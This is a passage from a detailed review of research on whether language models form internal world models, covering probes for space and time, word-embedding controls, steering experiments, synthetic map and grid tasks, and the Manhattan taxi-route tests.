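Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name barely changed the scores, so the models apparently compute a place's location whether or not they are asked for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less.

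A more serious worry is that the network might represent only which country a place is in. Suppose its activations contain one direction for "in France" and another for "in Japan". A probe could multiply the first by 46 and the second by 36, add them up, and put every French place at latitude 46. It would score well, but those latitudes would come from the labels used to fit the probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probes without one country, then used them to locate places in that country. They measured each place's proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. It rose from 0.121 to 0.188 when a US state was left out and from 0.262 to 0.433 for a New York borough, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 for a century.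 The probes tended to place a left-out country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because a hierarchy of features for larger regions, such as "in western Europe", could produce the same pattern.

### Single neurons

They also found individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a work "was written in 19", so that it had to predict the decade, and fixed this neuron's activation at a series of values. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book.

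Switching off a "space neuron" increased the model's loss most where the next word named a region. In a passage calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the model gave the word about a seventh of its former probability. Switching off another space neuron increased the loss most on climate codes. These effects show that the model uses the neurons, but they would be the same if the neurons represented broad regions rather than coordinates.

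Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and time, and that these are basic ingredients of a world model. They conjecture, but do not show, that a fuller causal model builds on these representations. In *muddles about models*, Gary Marcus accepted their results but rejected their argument, arguing that a correlation with space is not a causal model of it. He was responding to an earlier version of the abstract, which contained the phrase "literal world models".

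### How word counts come to contain a map

The main alternative explanation starts from geographic patterns in the text itself. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) gives the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but connected by a bridge, so texts about the bridge mention both. Thousands of such shared mentions together indicate which places are near each other.

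Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out the mathematics. Methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe choose a vector wᵢ for each word so that, roughly,

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ log [Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ)],

where Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other and Pᵢ is how often word i occurs at all. The right-hand side is large when two words appear together more often than chance would produce. Karkada and colleagues assume that for place names it depends only on the distance between the places. A made-up case has three towns in a row:

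| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Centre | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| East | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If each vector is limited to two numbers, the best choice keeps the two strongest patterns in this table (its leading eigenvectors). West becomes (0.69, −0.67), Centre becomes (0.90, 0) and East becomes (0.69, 0.67). The second number is proportional to the town's position, so a linear probe could recover the position even though the method used no coordinates as input.

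With many places, the patterns are waves across the map, and the strongest ones change most slowly from place to place. A probe can add up a few of these waves to approximate latitude or longitude. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the 48 contiguous US states. A model given only the distances between the states' centres predicted patterns similar to those in word vectors and in a large language model.

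The map also remains when much of the direct evidence is removed. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two month names from their Wikipedia counts, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski", which appear more often near "December" than near "August", supplied the missing information. There is similar indirect evidence for places. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz found that names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while western ones are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Some words have correlations of up to 0.45 with a place's coordinates.

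Gurnee and Tegmark cite work by Louwerse and Benesh that found the spatial structure of even a fictional place, Middle-earth, in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

### The same names without a network

Static word embeddings are a natural control for claims about maps in language models. Liétard and colleagues used them in 2021 in a study of 3,527 cities. A linear probe on Word2Vec reduced the error in predicting the cities' coordinates by 50% compared with shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 36% for GPT-2 and 56% for the larger version of BERT, the best of the five language models they tested. All of these models were very small by later standards.

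Barenholtz applied the control to two of the lists Gurnee and Tegmark released, the 39,585 places and the 37,539 historical figures. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the 300-dimensional static embeddings of its words. With the original split into fitted and held-out names, these averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding. The published Llama-2 scores are 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84. Word associations therefore account for a large part of the original result, but Llama-2 scores clearly higher than the static embeddings.

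Most of the lead must come from what Llama-2's layers compute, not simply from combining the pieces of a name. Averaging the model's own input vectors over all the tokens of a name gave scores of only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the static embeddings. But much of the information the probe uses is also in static word vectors. When Barenholtz removed the part of the 7-billion-parameter model's activations that a linear function of the static vectors could predict, R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing an equally large random part left it almost unchanged.

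This kind of control can weaken the evidence from decoding even more in other tasks. In the story-tracking task described earlier, Liu's decoder was 98.1% accurate with Qwen2.5-7B's activations and 98.5% accurate when Liu replaced them with input embeddings of the current sentence.

Word vectors are also at a disadvantage when places or people share a name. The vector for "London" combines uses of the word for the English capital with uses for the city in Ontario. Barenholtz therefore tried entity vectors. Each one represents a single Wikipedia article and is computed from the words around links to that article and from the other articles it is linked with. Entity vectors are still static, but each represents the correct place or person. The next table covers only names that have an entity vector, 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 held-out figures. Half the predictions are off by more than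 the median error, which is measured as distance for places and in years for figures.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
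| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death by R², but they compare less well by median error. Pythia's median error is less than half theirs despite the equal R². This can happen because R² squares each error, so a few very large misses can outweigh many small ones. The comparison also favours the entity vectors in other ways. Each is already tied to the correct person or place, which a language model has to work out from the name, and they come from Wikipedia, which also supplied the lists.

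Barenholtz's results suggest that simple counts over broad text are enough to produce a rough map, and that a large network mainly helps by identifying which place a name refers to and locating that place more precisely. The results do not suggest that broad text is unnecessary for learning geography, because the static embeddings were also trained on it, GloVe's on 6 billion tokens and Word2Vec's on about 100 billion.

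### Countries and positions within them

High scores on these lists require little geographic knowledge. Guessing the average position of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. For historical figures, the century of death is enough for an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the deaths span nearly 2,800 years.

Barenholtz therefore measured how well each probe orders the places within a country, after subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values. On this measure, knowing only the country gives a correlation of zero. Llama-2-7B's correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia's were 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe's were 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, none of the three had a correlation above 0.12 for year of death. Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2's advantage lies mostly in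 choosing the right country or century, and that richer word associations would also improve this choice.

However, these correlations understate how much local geography the activations contain. A probe fitted to the whole world reduces its error mostly by getting countries right, and using information about positions within them helps little. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The overall R² was about 0.01, as expected, since a correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of the variation within countries, and that variation is only about 4% of the total. Also removing what static word vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 has a fair amount of information about where places are within a country, and static word vectors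 account for only part of it. Associations with provinces and regions might still explain the rest.

### Missing continents and periods

Leaving out one country leaves its neighbours in the data. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and every representation failed to predict locations there. Llama-2's R² over the five held-out continents was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under random splits. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing the average position. GloVe scored −0.52 for latitude and −0.89 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median longitude error was 152 degrees.

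This rules out straight latitude and longitude axes that hold for the whole world, but not a curved map. In the made-up example above, West and East have the same first number and Centre has a higher one, so even three towns in a row lie on a curve. Karkada and colleagues describe maps in language models as curved sheets. A linear probe can flatten such a sheet only over the area where the probe was fitted. Beyond that area, the probe can be badly wrong even if the network represents every place next to its true neighbours.

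The difference was clearer for dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left each out of the probe's training in turn. Llama-2's R² was 0.19 and Pythia's was 0.11, while the static word vectors and the entity vectors all scored below zero. The three middle periods are a fairer test because the probe was trained on dates both before and after them. Llama-2's median errors on these were 133, 108 and 97 years, compared with 174, 156 and 183 for GloVe. The entity vectors had matched Llama-2 under random splits but did worse on left-out periods. The language models therefore seem to have some ordering of dates that carries over to those periods, although an R² of 0.19 is still far from a reliable timeline.

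### Do models use the coordinates?

Static vectors don't produce answers, so Barenholtz's control cannot show whether a language model uses its map. Testing this requires interventions, which have worked better for dates than for places. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions in Llama-2-13B's activations that predict the model's own numeric answers to questions such as what year someone was born. Then they shifted the activations along these directions. As they increased the shift along one of them, the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year moved from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012.

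Over 100 held-out names per property, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the answer was 0.84 for birth year but 0.55 for longitude. The edits also changed answers to other questions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property that an edit was meant to change and 0.53 for the others. The gap was wider in the 13-billion-parameter model. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later, but some of the directions may make any number larger or smaller.

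In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on completing sentences that say which country a city is in. They used a probe to push the city's activations towards its true coordinates or away from them. Pushing towards them raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while pushing 80 steps away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. The drop is less impressive than it looks, because that many steps can take the activations to values that never occur in normal use.

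A more specific test moved the model's representation of Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan and its neighbours. These shifts were too small to change the classifier's answer. The effect was much weaker than that of the Othello edits.

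Even a successful edit would not show which map the model uses, because the real map and the map implied by word statistics mostly agree. Chen and colleagues tested only the real map. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a way to separate the two. Researchers could adjust the activations to fit either the real geography or the word statistics better, and compare how much each change improves the model's predictions. This would be most useful where the two maps disagree, as they may for Australia, whose name probably occurs more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

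Models' answers suggest that any map they use is coarse. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (2024) asked for the direction from one city to another. On seven questions where the positions of the states or countries suggest the wrong answer, Llama-2 was right 7.1% of the time, compared with 88.6% on seven others. GPT-4 scored 32.9% and 85.7%. The models may reason from the positions of regions instead of those of the cities. However, the misleading pairs also tended to require more precision. For instance, Toronto is southeast of Portland but only 4 degrees off due east, and the models usually answered "east".

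Newer work has mostly studied other kinds of spatial task. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) covers models including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems such as working out how objects relate to each other in space. Probes reached an R² of at most 0.40. Patching activations in the middle layers shifted the answers as predicted, but the features that mattered for one kind of spatial problem overlapped little with those for another. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) is closer to geography, with prompts about what is "near" 249 named places or within a stated distance of them. In its preliminary results, the patches seem to have worked mainly by disrupting the number in the prompt, so the model responded to "near" instead of the stated distance.

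## When and why representations form during training

The studies of Llama-2 examined a finished model whose training text the researchers could not vary. The studies show that the model holds geographic information, but not when that information formed or what in the data produced it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested both in a small artificial setting, keeping the world the same and changing only the data drawn from it.

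### Seven tasks on one map

Park's world is a flat map of 5,075 real cities. Each city has a random number as its name, so the name gives no clue to the location. The training data are geometry questions with their answers, such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree. The other six tasks ask for:

- the area of a triangle of cities
- the angle that three cities form
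- the compass direction from one city to another
- the perimeter of a polygon
- whether a city lies inside the outline of a group of others
- whether two lines between cities cross

The coordinates never appear in the data. A six-layer transformer reads each line one character at a time and learns to predict the next, much as a language model does. Park generated a million lines per task and trained each model on 42 million lines in total, repeating data as needed.

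In the model trained only on angles, the cities' activations were random at first. The loss fell a little, then plateaued while nearby cities began to cluster. When the loss started falling again, the cities settled into an arrangement that matched the real map. The R² of a linear probe for the coordinates began to rise shortly before the model's accuracy on angles did. The arrangement was essentially fixed after about 15% of training, or roughly 49,000 of 328,000 steps, while accuracy kept rising. Presumably the rest of training mostly improved how the model computed angles from a map it already had.

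When Park trained a model on each of the seven tasks alone, coordinates could be decoded with an R² close to 1 for six of them. Varied data are therefore not necessary for coordinates to become decodable. Enough data on one suitable task can be sufficient, as with Othello-GPT. The arrangement of the cities still differed between tasks, which a near-perfect probe score does not show. When Park plotted the directions in which the activations vary most, the cities formed thread-like strands after training on distance, a sheet after training on angles, and separate clusters after training on compass directions.

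### More tasks, more similar maps

Park compared these arrangements using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two sets of activations are. For each model, one takes the activations for the same n cities, subtracts their average, and computes the dot product of every pair of cities. This gives an n × n table for each model, K and L, showing which cities have similar activations. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

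CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score ranges from 0, when the two tables have nothing in common, to 1, when the cities have the same relations to each other in both models, apart from overall scale. Rotating one model's activations doesn't change the score. This is useful because there is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to use the same directions for the same property.

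For models trained on different single tasks, CKA in the fifth layer was as low as 0.48, and the distance task gave the least typical representation. For models trained on two tasks each, every comparison was above 0.84. Because some of those models shared a task, Park also averaged CKA over only the models that didn't, and it was still about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. A third task raised it further only in layer 3. With all seven tasks, no probe was needed to see a world map, because a plot of the main directions of variation already looked like one.

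These results support the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argue that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so separately trained models are more likely to end up with similar representations as they learn more tasks. This is one reason they give for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, their idea that networks trained on different kinds of data might converge on similar representations.

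Park concludes that the variety of tasks, not just the quantity of data, causes the convergence. The design mostly supports this, since every model trained on 42 million lines. However, a model with two tasks saw twice as many different lines, each half as often, so task variety was not the only thing that changed.

Training on more than one task also made line crossings learnable. A model trained only on crossings stayed near chance, and a probe could not recover the coordinates from it. When Park paired crossings with any other task, the model learned both, even though it saw only half as many crossing questions. Park suggests that the other task leads the model to represent coordinates, which it can then use to work out crossings. Language pretraining did not help in this way with Othello, perhaps because language has little in common with the game, whereas Park's tasks all depend on the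 same map.

### Adding cities afterwards

Park next tested whether the seven-task model could extend its map to 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. Park fine-tuned the model on 100,000 lines about these cities from a single task, mixed with some of the original data so that the model would not forget what it had learned. If all seven tasks use one map, learning the new cities' positions through one task should be enough for the model to do the other six tasks with those cities.

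Fine-tuning on angles substantially improved the model's answers to Atlantis questions of every kind. After fine-tuning on distances, the model could answer distance questions about Atlantis but did no better on the other tasks. Park calls a task "divergent" if training on it alone produces a representation unlike those from other tasks, and distance was the only clear example. Fine-tuning on one task tended to help another more if the two had produced similar representations in single-task models. This is surprising because the similarity was measured in separate models, while the fine-tuned model had learned all the tasks together.

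Adding distance questions could even do harm. Park fine-tuned the model on each of the 21 pairs of tasks, expecting training on a pair to work as well for any task as training on whichever of its two tasks worked better alone. Pairs that included distance consistently did worse than expected. Park also fitted a probe on ordinary cities and used it to locate the cities of Atlantis. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distance. In a model that had seen Atlantis from the start of pretraining, the probe located the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others.

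Park's explanation is that fine-tuning on distance stores the new cities in parts of the activations that the other tasks do not use. A model twice as wide had the same problem, so lack of capacity is probably not the cause. The evidence is correlational and depends heavily on one unusual task in small models. Still, it suggests that order can matter, because the same cities joined the map when the model learned them during pretraining but not always when Park added them later. Order was not the only difference, though, since pretraining also covered Atlantis in all seven tasks and used a learning rate 30 times higher.

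### Features across checkpoints

Researchers can follow the same process in real language models if developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, as they did for Pythia and OLMo. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, within the first 1.4% of the 286-billion-token training run.

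It is harder to see what changed inside the model, because a feature may have different directions at different checkpoints. A crosscoder matches features by describing several checkpoints with one shared list. For each token, it takes the activations x_c from every checkpoint c, converts them into a list of features f, and uses that list to rebuild each checkpoint's activations:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

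x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.

Here, E_c and D_c are learned weights for each checkpoint, b and b_c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once. Bayazit and colleagues used 16,384 features, of which only a few are active on any token.

They then estimated how much switching off each feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. The next table gives each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect in the Pythia model.

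| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Some features fade, some matter only for a while, and some appear late. Generally, features for particular word pieces gave way to features for grammatical classes. In BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, many early features worked in only one language. By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important features than before, while Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with them.

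Features kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, whereas Park's maps were fixed early. The difference may arise because ordinary text has many rarer patterns left to learn after the common ones. The labels in the table are partly subjective, because Bayazit and colleagues assigned them by reading the passages that activated each feature most. They also estimated each feature's effect from gradients instead of switching off every feature in turn.

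### When false-belief answers appear

A model's grammatical ability is weak evidence of whether it keeps track of the situation a text describes. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tests this with 192 short stories. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. David returns, and the story ends "David thinks the wine is in the". The model is correct if it gives "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In other versions, David sees Marta move the wine, which makes "fridge" correct, or the last sentence says that David "goes to get the wine from the" instead of what he thinks.

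Pythia models of every size, trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance. The smallest OLMo 2 model did little better despite having more training data. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. This ability therefore seems to need both a large model and a great deal of text, and it appears much later than subject–verb agreement.

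Even then, the two larger models performed above chance on false beliefs only if the sentence included "thinks". Without it, they usually chose the wine's true location. Late in pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly got worse at stories in which David had seen the move and the sentence included "thinks". The model had apparently learned to treat "thinks" as a sign that someone is mistaken, whether or not the story supports this.

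Post-training helped most with the hardest version, which involved a false belief but did not use the word "thinks". Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, clearly raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on that version but did not remove the bias caused by "thinks".

Rivière and colleagues also asked about plain facts in the stories. The same model learned where the object was at the start and end, and who had moved it, earlier and more reliably than it learned what people believed. One would expect this order if answers about beliefs depend on a representation of events. But the model often failed to identify who had put the object in its original place. When asked where Marta thinks the wine is, it favoured the garage, although she had put it in the fridge herself. These tests measured only the model's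 answers, so they do not show what it represented internally.

### How often a fact has to occur

The total number of training tokens doesn't show how often a model has seen a particular fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted this for two dozen kinds of fact, or relations, such as which city is a country's largest or who runs a company. They also tested whether each relation is linear, meaning that o ≈ Ws + b holds with the same W and b for nearly every subject. Here s is the activations at the subject's name in a middle layer, and o is the final activations, from which the model predicts the answer. Some of the relations were linear in this sense.

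Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They used the formula to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give the answer for another. For example, they might edit the activations for "Miles Davis" so that the model predicts he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that work is the relation's causality score.

The counts came from the actual training data of OLMo at eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together, compared with 0.66 for subjects alone and 0.59 for answers alone. Relations became almost perfectly linear, with an average score above 0.9, once their pairs had appeared together often enough:

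| Model | Average number of joint appearances |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | about 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | about 4,000 |

The stage of training made little difference to whether a relation was represented linearly. If the relation's pairs were common enough, its representation was usually linear by the 41-billion-token checkpoint. The smaller model needed more examples, although three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size. No experiment deliberately varied the frequencies, so common relations may be easier to represent for reasons other than frequency.

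Linear structure sometimes came before correct answers. For the relation between foods and countries, the causality score was 65% when accuracy was only 42%, which resembles the early rise in Park's probe scores. In an opposite case, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. A model can therefore recall many facts of one kind without a single linear rule that covers them all.

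### Why predicting moves can produce a map

Joint appearances of words matter partly because patterns in them can already contain a map, as in Karkada and colleagues' account of place names. Karkada and colleagues also explain why the circle of months survives when they delete every joint appearance of two months. The deletion affects only 12 × 12 entries in the table of joint appearances, while the seasonal pattern grows stronger with the number of seasonal words in the vocabulary. With enough seasonal words, the deletion barely changes the strongest patterns. They also cite evidence that language models learn associations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones, so maps of this kind may form early.

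In other cases, the relevant state depends on a whole sequence. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) analyses a case simple enough to solve exactly. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and takes 20 random steps left, right, up or down. In the basic version, it must finish where it started, and every route that does so is equally likely. A small transformer sees up to seven moves and predicts the next one.

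The best prediction depends only on where the walker is and how many steps remain. For example, in a shorter walk of six steps, a walker that has gone right and then up is at (1, 1) and has four steps to get back to (0, 0). There are 24 ways to do this, and the probability of each move is the fraction of them that begin with it. The last column shows the probabilities for the same position in the full walk, with 18 steps left.

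| Next move | Ways to finish in 4 steps | Probability, 4 steps left | Probability, 18 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 0.375 | 0.278 |
| Down | 9 | 0.375 | 0.278 |
| Right | 3 | 0.125 | 0.222 |
| Up | 3 | 0.125 | 0.222 |

If the walker had gone up first and then right, every number would be the same. A network can therefore discard the order of the moves without predicting any worse, but it needs the position and the time to predict as well as possible throughout the walk.

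The trained transformers did almost exactly this. Their first attention layer gave nearly equal weight to all moves so far. It added opposite vectors to the residual stream for opposite moves, so averaging over all the moves gave the walker's position divided by the number of steps. In the example, right is (1, 0) and up is (0, 1), and their average is (0.5, 0.5) in either order. The layer also encoded the number of steps. These few quantities explained most of the variation in the activations, with a reverse R² of 0.86 to 0.99, far higher than in the image network that Kutluozen and colleagues tested.

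The experiment also included walkers with two possible endpoints and walkers with obstacles. After the attention layer, well-trained networks for different versions had similar representations, with a CKA (a similarity measure) of 0.95 to 0.97. The similarity fell sharply after the next layer, which turned the shared representation of position into probabilities for each version's moves.

The networks kept more information than the next prediction needed. In the version with obstacles, three positions allow the same two moves with the same probabilities but lead to different possibilities later, and the transformer represented them separately. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, predicted equally well. A probe could recover the walker's position from them too, but the position was mixed with other information instead of forming a clear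 map. Good prediction required the networks to track the position, while the form of the representation depended on the architecture. The experiment did not test new grids or longer walks, so it doesn't show how well either representation would work on them.

### Why a property may get a single direction

A network may represent the same property along different directions for different inputs. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out when the direction stays the same in a simplified network that has to represent shape and colour. They subtract the average activations for red circles from those for red squares, and do the same for blue circles and squares. The cosine similarity of these two differences, α, is 1 if shape has the same direction for both colours. The higher α is, the better a shape probe fitted only on red objects works on blue ones.

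For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues derived the value that α approaches at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here, νₓ describes the inputs and ν_y the target outputs. Each is the variation due to particular combinations of shape and colour, divided by the variation due to shape alone. If νₓ = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, the square root of their product is 0.1 and α = 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If either ratio is zero, α is 1. A clean signal in the inputs can therefore compensate for noisy targets. This may matter for language models, since the next token in a text is only one of many that could have followed.

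How α reaches this final value depends on the starting weights. When they are very small, α rises close to 1 and can stay there for a long time before it falls. A probe that transfers well at one checkpoint may therefore transfer less well later, even though the data hasn't changed. In small image networks, Yang and colleagues confirmed that larger starting weights lower the peak α during training. Adding layers raised the final α, as the theory predicts when the targets separate the two properties more cleanly than the inputs do.

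The exact solutions assume a symmetric dataset and no nonlinear steps, so they cannot be applied directly to a language model. An extension to nonlinear networks predicts that common nonlinear steps make a property's directions less consistent. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, on 18 differences between languages, such as that between English and Spanish. Removing the nonlinear step from the block just before the measured activations raised α in all 18 cases. In 17 of them, probes fitted on some words transferred to others at least as well as before, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

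## Manhattan taxi routes: does the model have a street map?

The grid-walker experiment tested networks only on walks like those in their training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave similar networks harder tests, based on the streets of Manhattan. They trained transformers from random weights to predict a taxi's next turn. Like Othello-GPT, these networks were trained on ample data from one domain only.

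### Three sets of routes

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the taxi's origin and destination, then its turns as compass directions (such as N, NW or E), then an end token. The sequences don't include coordinates or the names of intersections along the way.

Vafa and colleagues built three sets of routes. For the first, they took the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides and computed the shortest path between them. For the second, they imitated traffic by randomly lengthening the streets in 50 different ways, and computed the shortest paths again. For the third, they started each route at a random intersection and took between 3 and 100 random legal turns.

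The models for noisy paths and random walks had 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. The shortest-path model had 89 million parameters. All three produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time between pairs of points that were not in the training data. The shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time.

### Compression and distinction

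A high share of legal moves can be weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a model always gives each column a probability of one seventh. The model has no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. A model has recovered the rules exactly if it is always right about which next moves are legal, but it may have recovered almost nothing if it is only nearly always right.

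They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. Both rely on a classic theorem that, for any two different states of a finite-state system, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. Here, a state is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination.

The compression test compares two routes that lead to the same state. Suppose one taxi drives north and then east, another drives east and then north, and both reach the same corner with the same destination. The same continuations are then legal for both. The test samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checks the probability the model gives each move in them after the second. The pair fails if any move has a probability below 1%.

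The distinction test compares two different states. Suppose a taxi can drive north from both corner X and corner Y, but can then continue north only if it started from X. The continuation "north, north" separates the two corners, even though the same next moves are legal from both. Recall is the share of separating continuations that the model accepts from X and rejects from Y. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts from X and rejects from Y that are in fact legal from X and illegal from Y.

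| | Shortest paths | Noisy paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Legal next moves | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Current intersection, linear probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision / recall | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
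| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The random-walk model told different places apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. Its compression score was 100% when the test looked only one move ahead, so it fails only on longer continuations. The score also depends heavily on the cut-off, which was 1%. It fell to 0.16 at 10% and rose to 0.99 at one in a million. Loosening the cut-off does not solve the problem, though, because distinction recall dropped to 0.11 at one in a million.

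The last two rows come from a test that randomly replaces some of the model's moves with other legal moves. The models trained on shortest or noisy paths did very poorly. The random-walk model did well until detours were very frequent. When Vafa and colleagues instead substituted the legal move that the model rated least likely, 51% of the random-walk model's routes were valid at the 75% level.

### Drawing the map from the model's routes

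Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's output. They sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and about 20% of the routes were invalid. Their algorithm follows each route along real streets where it can. When a route turns where there is no street, the algorithm adds whichever street makes the longest stretch of the remaining route possible. The resulting map had flyovers across other streets, and some streets labelled northwest ran east.

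As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed one direction in 20% of them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the model's was, so isolated random mistakes cannot explain the model's strange map. But the control doesn't rule out that the model has the right map and sometimes loses track of where the taxi is. The model would then choose a turn that is legal at some other intersection but not at the taxi's actual one, and the algorithm would have to add a nonexistent street there.

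They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City", and that a model with an incoherent world model can do impressive things but will be fragile on related tasks. Of the two Othello networks described earlier, the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

Pretrained language models did poorly too. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often judged a further statement possible after one set and impossible after the other. The best score among these models, all now old, was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

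### The map inside the model

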